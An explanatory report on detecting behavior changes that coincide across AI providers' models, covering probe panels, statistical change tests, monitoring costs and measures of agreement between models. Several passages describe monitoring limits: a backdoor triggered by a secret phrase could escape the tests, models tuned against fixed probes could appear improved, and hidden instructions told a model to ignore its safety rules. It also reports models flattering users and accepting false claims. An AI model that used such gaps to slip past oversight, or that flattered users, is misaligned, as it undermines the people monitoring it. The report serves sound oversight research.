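# Detecting anomalous correlation across AI providers without sharing model internals

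## The question and the basic ideas

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on the computers of a limited number of companies. Here, a provider is a company that runs such a model and serves its answers to users. Providers watch their own models for faults. Cross-provider monitoring would mean watching several providers' models together to notice when they begin to change in step, without access to the confidential parts of any of them. It would need methods from machine learning, statistics, cryptography, epidemic surveillance and AI regulation.

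An invented example illustrates the ideas throughout. Every day, a tester sends the same 200 prompts, called probes, to one model from each of five providers to see whether the answers change. For months, each model refuses about 4% of the probes, or eight a day. Then, within one week, the refusal rate rises to 6%, or twelve a day, at all five providers. The 4% starting rate is realistic. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) reports refusal rates between 1.2% and 3.9%, depending on the system, for models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek that were asked to repeat Wikipedia pages on social issues.

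An engineer at one of the five companies might notice the rise in that company's own figures. She would look for a recent update to explain it, might well find one, and would have no reason to suspect that four competitors had the same problem. A regulator who relies on incident reports, which are notices that a specific harmful or dangerous event has occurred, would probably not hear about it, since four extra refusals a day do no visible harm. Only someone who can compare all five series can see that the rises coincide, and even that person learns little about the reason. A common cause may have affected all five models, five unrelated updates may have been released in the same week, or the tester's own software for recognizing refusals may have changed while the models stayed the same.

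It is still worth looking because one fault, attack or attempt at manipulation may reach many models at once, for instance through a shared supplier, while each company sees only its own part. A company can also miss problems in its own systems. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. They also cite three incidents that year in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered standing instructions because of rogue employees or bad updates. Each case involved a single company, so together they are evidence that changes can get past a company's checks, but not that changes spread between companies. Current monitoring would be poorly suited to catching a change that did spread.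 According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), companies monitor their systems using the operational data they can access, while public incident databases and market regulators look across the industry, mainly through media reports and public disclosures. Neither group compares how the models themselves behave from week to week.

### Three things called correlation

People use the word "correlation" for several patterns that need different data and support different conclusions.

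Plain agreement means that the models give similar answers at the same time. If all five models refuse the same eight probes every day for a year, they agree strongly, but nothing unusual has happened. Models from different companies agree for many ordinary reasons, so high agreement alone is not a sign of trouble.

A synchronized shift is a change in the behavior of two or more providers' models within the same short period, such as the rise from 4% to 6%. It does not necessarily make the models more alike. The four extra refusals at each provider may be on the same four probes, which would raise agreement, or on different probes at each provider, twenty in all, which would lower it. These cases suggest different explanations, but a monitor that stores only daily totals cannot distinguish them.

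The remaining pattern is co-movement. Suppose every provider's average stays at 4% and its daily counts scatter around eight as before, but from some date onward a high day at one provider is also a high day at the others. This is also a shift, because the relation between the series has changed. No company could find it in its own data, because the average and the spread would both look normal.

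There are few published examples of synchronized shifts, and the most suggestive one is hard to interpret. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. On September 3, the answers of several Claude and GPT models changed abruptly and stayed changed, while those of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. No known model update explains the change. It was prominent in questions that asked for predictions and absent from questions about the election process. The change was also slight. For example, when asked to forecast vote shares, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had typically begun by saying that accurate prediction was not possible, and afterwards it began with an apology.

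The researchers' queries to another provider, Perplexity, switched to a different model version on September 3, which they mention only in a footnote on another matter. Somebody may therefore have edited the querying software that day, and such an edit could have shifted the results for several companies' models at once. This is somewhat more plausible because the researchers were querying a fixed, dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini's results did not shift, which counts against this explanation, though not decisively. The changes coincided in time, but no cause has been established.

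Slower changes shared by several chatbots are easier to document. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests leading chatbots with false claims from the news and records whether they repeat the claim, debunk it or decline to answer. The figures in NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report Finds that AI Models Spread Falsehoods* (2025) imply that the ten chatbots declined to answer about 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. So every chatbot that had been declining to answer stopped within the year. Comparing only those two months cannot show whether any two chatbots stopped in the same week.

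### Why answers vary, and how much variation matters

A model asked the same thing twice may give two different answers. It builds an answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities, here for token i:

P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

The system draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73% of the time at T = 1 and 99.995% of the time at T = 0.1.

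A system can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always takes the top token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero on an open model. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause was the load on the server. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other requests there are. A different batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one the system picks.

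A model therefore has an output distribution for each prompt, which is the set of answers it could give and the probability of each. When Dai and colleagues reran four of their prompts 100 times each on GPT-4.1, the model explicitly refused to repeat the page "History of abortion" every time, "Abortion" 88 times, "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times and "Skilled worker" never. It had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular collection. One answer to such a prompt is very weak evidence of whether the model has changed. The useful comparison is between distributions, which a tester can only estimate from many answers.

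In the five-provider example, suppose that one model's true refusal rate is still 4% and that each of the 200 daily probes is an independent draw. Chance alone will then produce twelve or more refusals, a rate of at least 6%, on about 11% of days. This 11% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing has changed. A single day at 6% is therefore unremarkable. Over a week, a 6% rate means 84 refusals in 1,400 probes instead of the expected 56, and the p-value drops to about 0.0002.

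A monitor needs a rule for when to raise an alarm, and an alarm when nothing has changed is a false alarm. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at 14 or more refusals in a day. This rule gives a false alarm on about 3% of ordinary days, so testing five providers daily for a year, which takes 1,825 tests, would produce about 57 false alarms. Power is the probability that a test raises the alarm when there is a real change of a given size. If the true refusal rate has risen to 6%, the daily rule has a power of only about 32%. Pooling a week of answers and raising the alarm at 69 or more refusals out of 1,400 increases the power to about 96%, with a false alarm rate just under 5% per week, but the monitor must wait for the week to end.

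Real refusal counts don't vary the way independent draws would. Some probes almost always draw a refusal and others almost never do, which makes the daily count steadier than the calculation assumes. A busy server or a small software change can affect many answers at once, which makes the count more variable. To handle this, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compared each model with its own recent history and flagged a change only when their measure was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average. A threshold that high reduces false alarms but will miss smaller changes.

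If the chance of such a week is 0.0002 at one provider, the chance at all five would be about 4 in 10^19 if the five models varied independently, but whether they do is the point in dispute. The monitor therefore needs a null model, a statistical description of how much agreement to expect when the models are linked by nothing more than ordinary common influences. Anomalous correlation is agreement or simultaneous change beyond what a stated null model predicts. A tiny p-value against "nothing changed" is good evidence that something did change, but it is no evidence that the cause was unusual.

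### What is visible without the internals

Model internals are the weights (the billions of numbers set during training), the activations (the intermediate values the model computes while it answers), the training data and the unreleased code. Providers have strong commercial and security reasons to keep these private. Without them, an observer still has the model's answers, the counts and rates that anyone can compute from those answers, and any incident reports the provider files or publishes.

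The line between a model's internals and its outputs is somewhat blurry. Researchers on change detection use "white-box" for access to the weights or other internals, and "black-box" for access to only the returned text. Chauvin and colleagues use "grey-box" for an intermediate case, in which the provider also returns log probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities described above. Log probabilities are outputs, and some providers offer them to any customer. The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues obtained them from 23% of the endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) it could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. But the same study notes that researchers have used log probabilities to work out proprietary details of a model, including the size of its internal representation. A provider could therefore reasonably class them with the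 internals, so a monitoring scheme that depends on them cannot count on every company taking part.

### Two routes

An observer can probe the models from outside with no permission beyond a customer account. The results are comparable because every provider gets the same prompts on the same schedule. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for probing continuously, partly because nobody can go back and ask what a model would have answered last month. But probes differ from real use. Cen and colleagues queried the models through programming interfaces, and they acknowledge that the chatbots most people use often behave differently. Probing also shows that something changed without showing what it was. For a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes they had found, but two did not reply and two said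 they could not share details.

The alternative is to use the providers' private logs. These record what actual users asked and received, in volumes no outside tester could afford, and each company could compute a simple figure such as its weekly refusal rate and contribute only that. The difficulty is in sharing the data. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists privacy preservation and infrastructure for sharing insights among the key challenges in tracking how people use AI. Logs also have a statistical drawback. Users' questions change with the news, so refusals could rise at all five providers in one week because millions of people started asking about the same sensitive event, even if no model had changed. Fixed probes rule out that explanation, so the two kinds of data are most informative together.

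### Whether such a system exists

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public account of a system in operation that uses either route to test several providers' models jointly for synchronized shifts. A company or government agency might run one without disclosing it.

Many of the parts needed for probing already exist. The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers. It tested each endpoint separately and reports no test of whether the changes coincided. Dai and colleagues' system, AI Watchman, reruns its prompts every two weeks and covers two companies. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covered 11 chatbots in May 2026, but its checks are too far apart to show in which week a change occurred. In November 2026, a public website, AI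 Stupid Level's *AI drift detection*, was probing models from six providers as often as every hour, and it describes its checks as running "model by model".

Metaxa and Engler call for researchers to develop the infrastructure for continuous monitoring, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes "large implementation gaps" in monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem. Institutions that might host this work are under discussion. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a standards body that the three companies hope to launch by early 2027, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. But an auditor who saw only one company's data would still have the same problem as the engineer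 in the example.

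## Measuring each model from outside with repeated test prompts

An outside tester sends a set of prompts to every provider's programming interface (API) on a schedule. She stores each raw answer with the time, the settings and the exact model name she requested, then turns each batch of answers into a number. Over time, these numbers form a stream of measurements for each provider. Some measurements detect very small changes but don't show what changed. Others track a particular behavior, such as refusing, and move only when that behavior does. A cross-provider monitor needs both kinds because two models can change in the same week in different ways.

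### What a model name refers to

A model name does not always refer to the same model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked what nine providers disclose about changes to their models. All nine offer dated or versioned names, but many customers use an alias, a general name that the provider can switch to a newer model. Only two of the nine publish a central list of which version each alias currently refers to. DeepSeek has offered the name "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 but has used it for several versions. None of the nine publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model behind a name is the one in the company's safety evaluations.

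Dated names are steadier, but they don't guarantee that the same system is answering. OpenAI labels its answers with a "system fingerprint" that identifies the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these labels for six model names over two months and concluded that none of the names, including the dated ones, was stable enough to identify one system. The answers may not differ noticeably when the label changes, so the tester still has to examine them.

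It makes sense to track both kinds of name. A dated stream should stay flat, so a jump there is more surprising than in an alias stream, which will jump at every new release. Providers' terms of service may also be an obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, or prohibit competitive uses in ways that could discourage outside testing.

### How a two-sample test works

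To find out whether a model has changed, the tester compares an earlier and a later batch of its answers to the same prompts. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The tester computes a distance between the two batches and works out how large it would be by chance if the model had not changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

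MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two different answers from the earlier batch, y and y′ are two different answers from the later batch, and E means the average over all pairs. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two answers are. The formula adds the average similarity within each batch and subtracts twice the average similarity between the batches. If the model has not changed, answers from different dates resemble each other as much as answers from the same date, so the result is close to zero.

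Suppose the tester sends one probe four times in March and gets three answers and one refusal. In April she gets one answer and three refusals. Let k be 1 if two replies are of the same kind and 0 if they are not. Half of the pairs of March replies match (3 of 6), and so do half of the April pairs. Of the 16 pairs with one reply from each month, 6 match, a fraction of 0.375. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

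She can use a permutation test to judge whether 0.25 is large. She pools the eight replies, splits them into two groups of four in every possible way, and computes the MMD for each split. Of the 70 splits, 34 give an MMD of 0.25 or more, so the p-value is 34/70, or 0.49. The apparent reversal from mostly answering to mostly refusing is therefore not evidence of change. With 40 replies a month in the same proportions, the MMD is 0.48 and the p-value is about 0.000015.

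This kernel fails on longer answers, because two paragraphs almost never match exactly even when they come from the same model. Gao and colleagues instead line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where they have the same token or character. They tested whether this could distinguish open models from altered copies, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Some copies were quantized, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits to save money, and others had a hidden statistical watermark in their text. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%.

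### Tests that show that something changed

A two-sample test needs reference answers to compare with. If a company has published a model's weights, the tester can run her own copy to get them. Gao and colleagues did this for 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. For closed models such as Claude or GPT, the only reference is the model's own earlier answers.

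Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) make fuller use of a local copy in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. For each of 100 prompts, they request one answer from the commercial service and generate 100 from the copy. They score every answer by the probability the copy assigns to its words, then rank the commercial answer among the other 100. If the two models are the same, the commercial answer is equally likely to take any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should be spread evenly. An uneven spread indicates a different model. They send each prompt only once and take the prompts from real conversations, which makes it hard for a provider to recognize the test and treat it specially.

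This test reliably caught hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules. It caught 4-bit quantization some of the time, but for two of three models it flagged 8-bit quantization no more often than its 5% false alarm rate. It also requires the model's weights, so it doesn't work on closed models.

Cost is the main obstacle to frequent testing. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues estimate that running Gao and colleagues' test every hour would cost $146 a year per endpoint at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while their own method would cost $0.14. Their method sends the letter "x" and requests one token of output along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. It then averages each token's log probability over a batch of requests and measures how far the averages have moved from those of an earlier batch.

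To compare the methods, they made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, some barely different from the original. They scored each method by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is one small adjustment of the weights. Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670. It performed much worse than in their own experiments, probably because many of these alterations were much smaller.

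Log probabilities are unavailable on most endpoints, so Chauvin and colleagues later looked for a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. Their method, B3IT, uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. By the temperature formula, these prompts make small changes to a model easy to detect at low temperature. If two tokens are tied and an update raises the score of one by 0.1, its probability at a temperature of 1 goes from 50% to 52.5%, which would take thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it goes from 50% to 99.995%, and a few answers are enough. If one token is already well ahead, the same update has no visible effect at low temperature.

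To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They sampled five border inputs 50 times each as a reference and three times each at every later check. In tests on altered open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year with hourly checks, while the nearest text-only competitor reached 0.88 and cost $67.

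But a single check is weak evidence. If two tokens are equally likely, three draws will all give the same token a quarter of the time, which looks the same as a broken tie. So when Chauvin and colleagues monitored live endpoints, they counted a change only if the readings stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four days.

Another drawback of B3IT for cross-provider work is that border inputs for one model are essentially unrelated to those for another, so each provider needs its own prompts, and the tester may have to find new ones after every change. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe Stability Monitor, which avoids this by sending the same prompts to every endpoint. It makes 800 short requests per check, converts the first token of each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning,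 and compares the batches using a distance built much like the MMD.

They tested it on a model they hosted themselves. The system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the next check, and raised no false alarms. A change of temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Smallest change caught in tests | Main gap |
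|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text answers, plus earlier answers or a local copy | Under $1 per audit; $146 a year if hourly | 42 steps of fine-tuning, more than half the time | Small changes |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text answers and a local copy of the model | 100 requests per test, plus 10,000 local answers | 4-bit quantization, some of the time | Closed models |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year if hourly | One step of fine-tuning | Most endpoints do not return log probabilities |
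| B3IT | Text answers at very low temperature | $2.20 a year if hourly | One step of fine-tuning (AUC 0.87) | Different prompts for each model |
| Stability Monitor | Text answers | 800 short requests per check | Temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, after 18 checks | Many requests |

Stability Monitor also computes how far each provider's answers are from the pooled answers of all other providers serving the same model, then divides that distance by the group's median. This is a good way to find a single anomalous host, but Leshin and colleagues point out that the score responds to individual outliers and not to uniform shifts. It would barely change if every host shifted in the same way on the same day. A monitor for synchronized shifts should therefore compare each provider first with its own past, and only then with other providers.

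### How often endpoints change without notice

The log-probability study by Chauvin and colleagues provides the largest set of field data. They found 37 suspected changes over a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The annual rate was 2.2 at Fireworks and 1.9 at Lambda, which both host open models, and 0.4 at xAI. They detected no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints in a combined 6.9 years. If changes occur independently, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year. The high threshold would also have hidden small changes. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, so the data contain little about the closed models that most people use.

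The border-input study found a higher rate. Eight of 53 endpoints changed in 23 days, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. With only eight events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 4.7. The two studies also used different thresholds and endpoints, so the higher rate does not show that changes have become more frequent.

Together AI, which hosts open models, disclosed one of the eight changes in its public changelog. On January 29, 2026, it began sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different Mistral model. Two more of the eight are particularly relevant to cross-provider monitoring because they affected the same DeepSeek model at two other hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to a newer version on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other hosts may have made a similar swap. If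 so, the shift occurred across several providers because they were all retiring the same old model.

Hosts of the same model can also differ widely in how stable they are. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found that nearly every check of the Kimi K2 model at DeepInfra registered a change, while no check did at Moonshot, the company that made the model. An endpoint like DeepInfra's would show a change in almost any week examined for coincidences. In December, the system flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

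These rates give a rough idea of how often changes should coincide by chance. If five endpoints each change independently 0.86 times a year, two or more would change in the same calendar week about once in seven years. At 2.4 changes a year each, this would happen about once a year. A monitor tracking hundreds of endpoints would record such coincidences routinely.

All of these studies tested programming interfaces, not the chatbots on companies' websites. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which Grok 4 scored a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the website in October 2025, the scores ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later they were between 70 and 75, although xAI had documented no new version. The average through the programming interface was 24.8 both times, so a tester using only the interface would have missed the change on the website.

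### Measuring what changed

None of the tests in the table can distinguish a model that has become less honest from one that has moved to new hardware. To learn what changed, the tester has to choose a behavior in advance and measure it.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether a model's behavior has changed. A program scores every answer between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. The test tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each new batch that the current model's scores will differ from the original model's. If the model has not changed, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so reaching $20 counts as a detection. The tester can check after every batch without raising the false alarm rate above 5%, and can set a tolerance so that the test ignores changes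 too small to matter.

When Richter and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered version nearly 80% of the time within 2,000 answers. It needed fewer answers to detect more heavily altered versions. They also found, unexpectedly, that a copy trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences became more toxic than a copy deliberately trained to refuse less. The test will probably miss a change confined to rare prompts, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

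The choice of scoring program matters more when there are several providers. If the tester uses another company's model to judge the answers and that company updates it, the scores for all five providers may jump on the same day, which would look exactly like a synchronized shift. Scores that a simple, fixed program can compute are therefore the safest.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) describes a set of tests built largely on this principle. Each sends the same fixed, public prompts to models from many companies. Where possible, the prompt forces a short reply, such as one word or yes or no, so the program only has to check which reply it was. For open conversations, a person lists behaviors to look for, models from several companies mark where those behaviors occur, and the person checks a sample. For coding agents, the test environment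 records what the agent did so the tester can compare it with what the agent said it did. The conversation tests cost a median of three cents per model and the agent test costs about two dollars per configuration, which is cheap enough to repeat every week.

The simplest test asks each model for a single word. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to "pick a word", and 46% of all the answers were "serendipity". The other prompts named categories, such as trees or tools. In 28 of the 96 categories tested, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. In the earlier version with 44 models, 94% of the answers for trees were oak and 94% of those for tools were hammer. Agreement this high between companies is normal, and the next section considers how to allow for it. The test is useful for monitoring because its results are easy to read. If several models switched from oak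 to maple in the same week, the tester would know exactly what had changed, although not why.

A second test measures whether a model agrees more when the user asks for agreement. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave 106 models 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh worded some prompts neutrally ("Is Luna the better choice?") and others to seek agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). Parikh suggested each option in turn, so a preference for one name would cancel out. The result is the change in the agreement rate from the neutral prompts to the "right?" prompts.

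In an earlier version of the study with 45 models, older models in every family agreed more when they saw "right?" and newer ones agreed less. The larger study found this reversal in five of six families, all except DeepSeek. The effect went from +4 percentage points to −28 in GPT models and from +7 to −39 in Claude models.

The reversal also depends on the wording of the neutral question. When Parikh used "Should I go with Luna?" as the neutral question, "right?" reduced agreement by an average of 17 points, and the age of the model made no clear difference. When the neutral question named both options, the average effect was close to zero, and the trend with age was weak and depended heavily on the GPT family. The wording matters because the effect is a difference between two rates, and the neutral rate alone ranged from 31% to 71% across the three wordings. When the user said "I've settled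 on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, so newer models have not simply learned to resist pressure.

Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" had a much more consistent effect, raising agreement in at least 97% of models under every wording, by 21 to 30 points on average. Because the two sentences differ by only one word, this comparison needs no neutral question, which makes it a better candidate for a long-running stream.

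Parikh's repeat of the "right?" test shows how steady such a stream might be. The effects moved by an average of four points between the two runs, and the models stayed in nearly the same order. But the effects for 22 of 91 models switched between statistically significant and not significant. A monitor should therefore store the measured values, because one that recorded only which models had a significant effect would have reported 22 changes, most of them probably noise.

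The reversal took place over several years of releases, so it is a shared trend rather than a synchronized shift. These tests have mainly compared one release with the next. No one has tested whether they could catch a sudden change in a model whose name stays the same, but nothing in their design prevents them from doing so.

### What a shared panel needs

To compare providers, the tester has to run all the streams as one experiment, called a panel here. Otherwise, the models can appear to differ only because she treated the providers differently, or all appear to change only because she changed her own methods.

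Prompts and settings have to stay identical between tests, because small differences can change a model's answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that models give less varied answers to the one-word prompts when they have to reply in JSON, a machine-readable format. If a tester switched her panel to JSON, every model would seem to become more conformist even if none of them had changed. The software a model runs in can also affect its answers. In Parikh's coding test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently went along with a user's false claim in three of six replies when it ran in Google's own tool, and in all six when it ran in another.

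Some settings cannot be identical across models. For example, reasoning models may need a much larger output limit because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Parikh had to raise the limit from 512 tokens to 8,192 for later models and reasoning models, and lists this as a possible influence on the results. The tester should at least keep each provider's settings constant over time, because a constant difference cannot cause a sudden shift.

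**Fixed timing.** The tester should query all providers within the same few hours and in a varying order, so that daily changes in server load do not affect one company more than another. Prompts that will be compared should also go out together. Parikh originally collected the neutral questions and the "right?" questions at different times, so an update in between could have looked like an effect of the wording. Collecting both in one run changed the average effect only from −7.2 to −7.5 points, which makes that explanation unlikely. The interval between checks limits how precisely the tester can date a change. With weekly checks, two changes six days apart may appear simultaneous.

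Testing can combine frozen prompts, which never change, with new ones. Only frozen prompts allow an exact comparison with last year, but companies may end up training on public prompts, intentionally or not. Parikh warns that a model tuned against one phrase could appear to have stopped flattering users while still giving in to a user who sounds unsure. Regularly writing new prompts of the same kind reduces this problem and makes the test harder for models to recognize. But the new prompts may be more difficult or more sensitive than the old ones. A batch that happened to include more sensitive questions would raise refusals at all five providers at once.

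The best protection against such mistakes is to include a control, an open-weight model that the tester runs on her own computer with the same weights, software and hardware throughout. It receives every prompt the commercial models do, and the same program scores its answers. If refusals rise from 4% to 6% at all five providers and in the control, the cause is in the prompts or the scoring, because the control cannot have changed. If the control stays at 4%, those explanations become much less likely.

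Zhu and colleagues' experiments show the value of comparing a model with itself. They ran identical models on two types of graphics chip, and their test detected a difference in 6% to 9% of trials, close to the 5% expected by chance. The MMD test detected one in 8% to 14%, so a change of hardware alone may produce extra alarms. The MMD test also flagged a Mistral model at one host in every trial. The rate fell to 21% once the researchers restored a space that the host was leaving out at the start of each answer.

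Querying a local model with the same software, as a control, might have helped explain the shift of September 3, 2024, in the study by Cen and colleagues. If an edit to that software caused the shift, the local model would probably have shifted too.

The control has to be sensitive to the fault in question. A model that never refuses anything will stay at 0% even if the new prompts are more provocative, so the tester should choose a control whose normal refusal rate is close to that of the commercial models, or run several controls. She should also keep the raw answers so that she can rescore old and new answers with the same version of the program.

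A local model also bypasses the internet services that carry requests to the commercial ones, so a fault in a gateway could disturb the streams of many companies in the same hour without affecting the control. On September 24, 2025, requests to the GPT-4.1 models for fewer than 16 tokens of output stopped working through the gateway OpenRouter, though they still worked through OpenAI's own interface. Chauvin and colleagues discovered this when their one-token requests began to fail. To catch such faults, the tester can also send some of the same prompts directly to each provider and check whether the results match.

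## How much agreement between models is normal

Agreement between AI models, even as high as it was on "oak" in the one-word test, is anomalous only if it exceeds what the null model predicts. Researchers have applied different null models to the same test results and reached opposite conclusions.

### Agreement by chance

Suppose that two models answer the same questions, that the first is right with probability p1 and the second with probability p2, and that nothing links them. The probability that both are right or both are wrong is

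p1 p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

If two models make errors independently and each is right 80% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of questions. If each is right 95% of the time, they will agree in this way on 90.5%. Accurate models therefore agree often because both are usually right.

The formula also applies to refusals. In the five-provider example, two models that each refuse 4% of the probes will by chance both answer or both refuse 92.3% of them. If both refusal rates rise to 6%, the expected agreement falls to 88.7%. A synchronized rise in refusals can therefore lower raw agreement, and the tester has to recalculate the expected agreement whenever the rates change.

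This null model treats all questions as equally hard, but real questions vary in difficulty. Suppose both models always get half the questions right and each has a 60% chance of getting each of the others right. Each still scores 80%. They agree on all the easy questions and on 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the hard ones, so the variation in difficulty alone raises their overall agreement from 68% to 76%.

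The effect is much larger for refusals, because they cluster on a few sensitive prompts. Suppose ten of the 200 probes are sensitive, and each model refuses each of those ten with 80% probability and never refuses the others. Each model still averages eight refusals a day. The two models will share an average of 6.4 of them, whereas the simple formula predicts 0.32. A tester who relied on the formula would find twenty times the expected number of joint refusals and might suspect a link, when the two companies only have similar ideas of what is sensitive.

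### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions that both get wrong. It leaves out right answers because accurate models are bound to agree on them. The data are the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, Stanford University's leaderboard.

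When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would have by choosing randomly.

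Kim and colleagues also found that, on Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher between models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher between models with the same base architecture. On HELM, which includes many proprietary models, agreement was only 2.2 points higher between models from the same company. Accuracy mattered more there, with agreement about 5.5 points higher when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher. The best models from competing companies therefore tend to make the same mistakes.

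One outlier is the pair of Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues found this from the models' answers alone and knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, but agreement that close is hard to explain without some direct relationship.

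The 60% average is much weaker evidence of a link, because models choose some wrong options more often than others. Suppose that on a typical question 75% of wrong answers go to one option, 20% to another and 5% to the last. Two models that err independently will then pick the same wrong option with probability 0.75² + 0.20² + 0.05², or about 60%. This unevenness alone would produce the HELM average. One could reply that models favor the same wrong options only because they learned from similar text, and that this is the kind of similarity worth measuring. Choosing a null model means deciding whether to count that similarity as ordinary.

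Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for chance and uses all the questions. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. Expected agreement is calculated with the earlier formula, except that two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same. For two models with 80% accuracy and four options per question, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%. If the models agree on 75% of questions, κ is 0.28.

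CAPA calculates observed agreement from the probabilities that the models assign to the options. If one model gives two options 51% and 49% and the other gives them 49% and 51%, their top choices differ, but their observed agreement is 50% because answers sampled from the two models would match half the time. If a provider doesn't return probabilities, the tester can assign 100% to the chosen option, so the measure also works with text alone.

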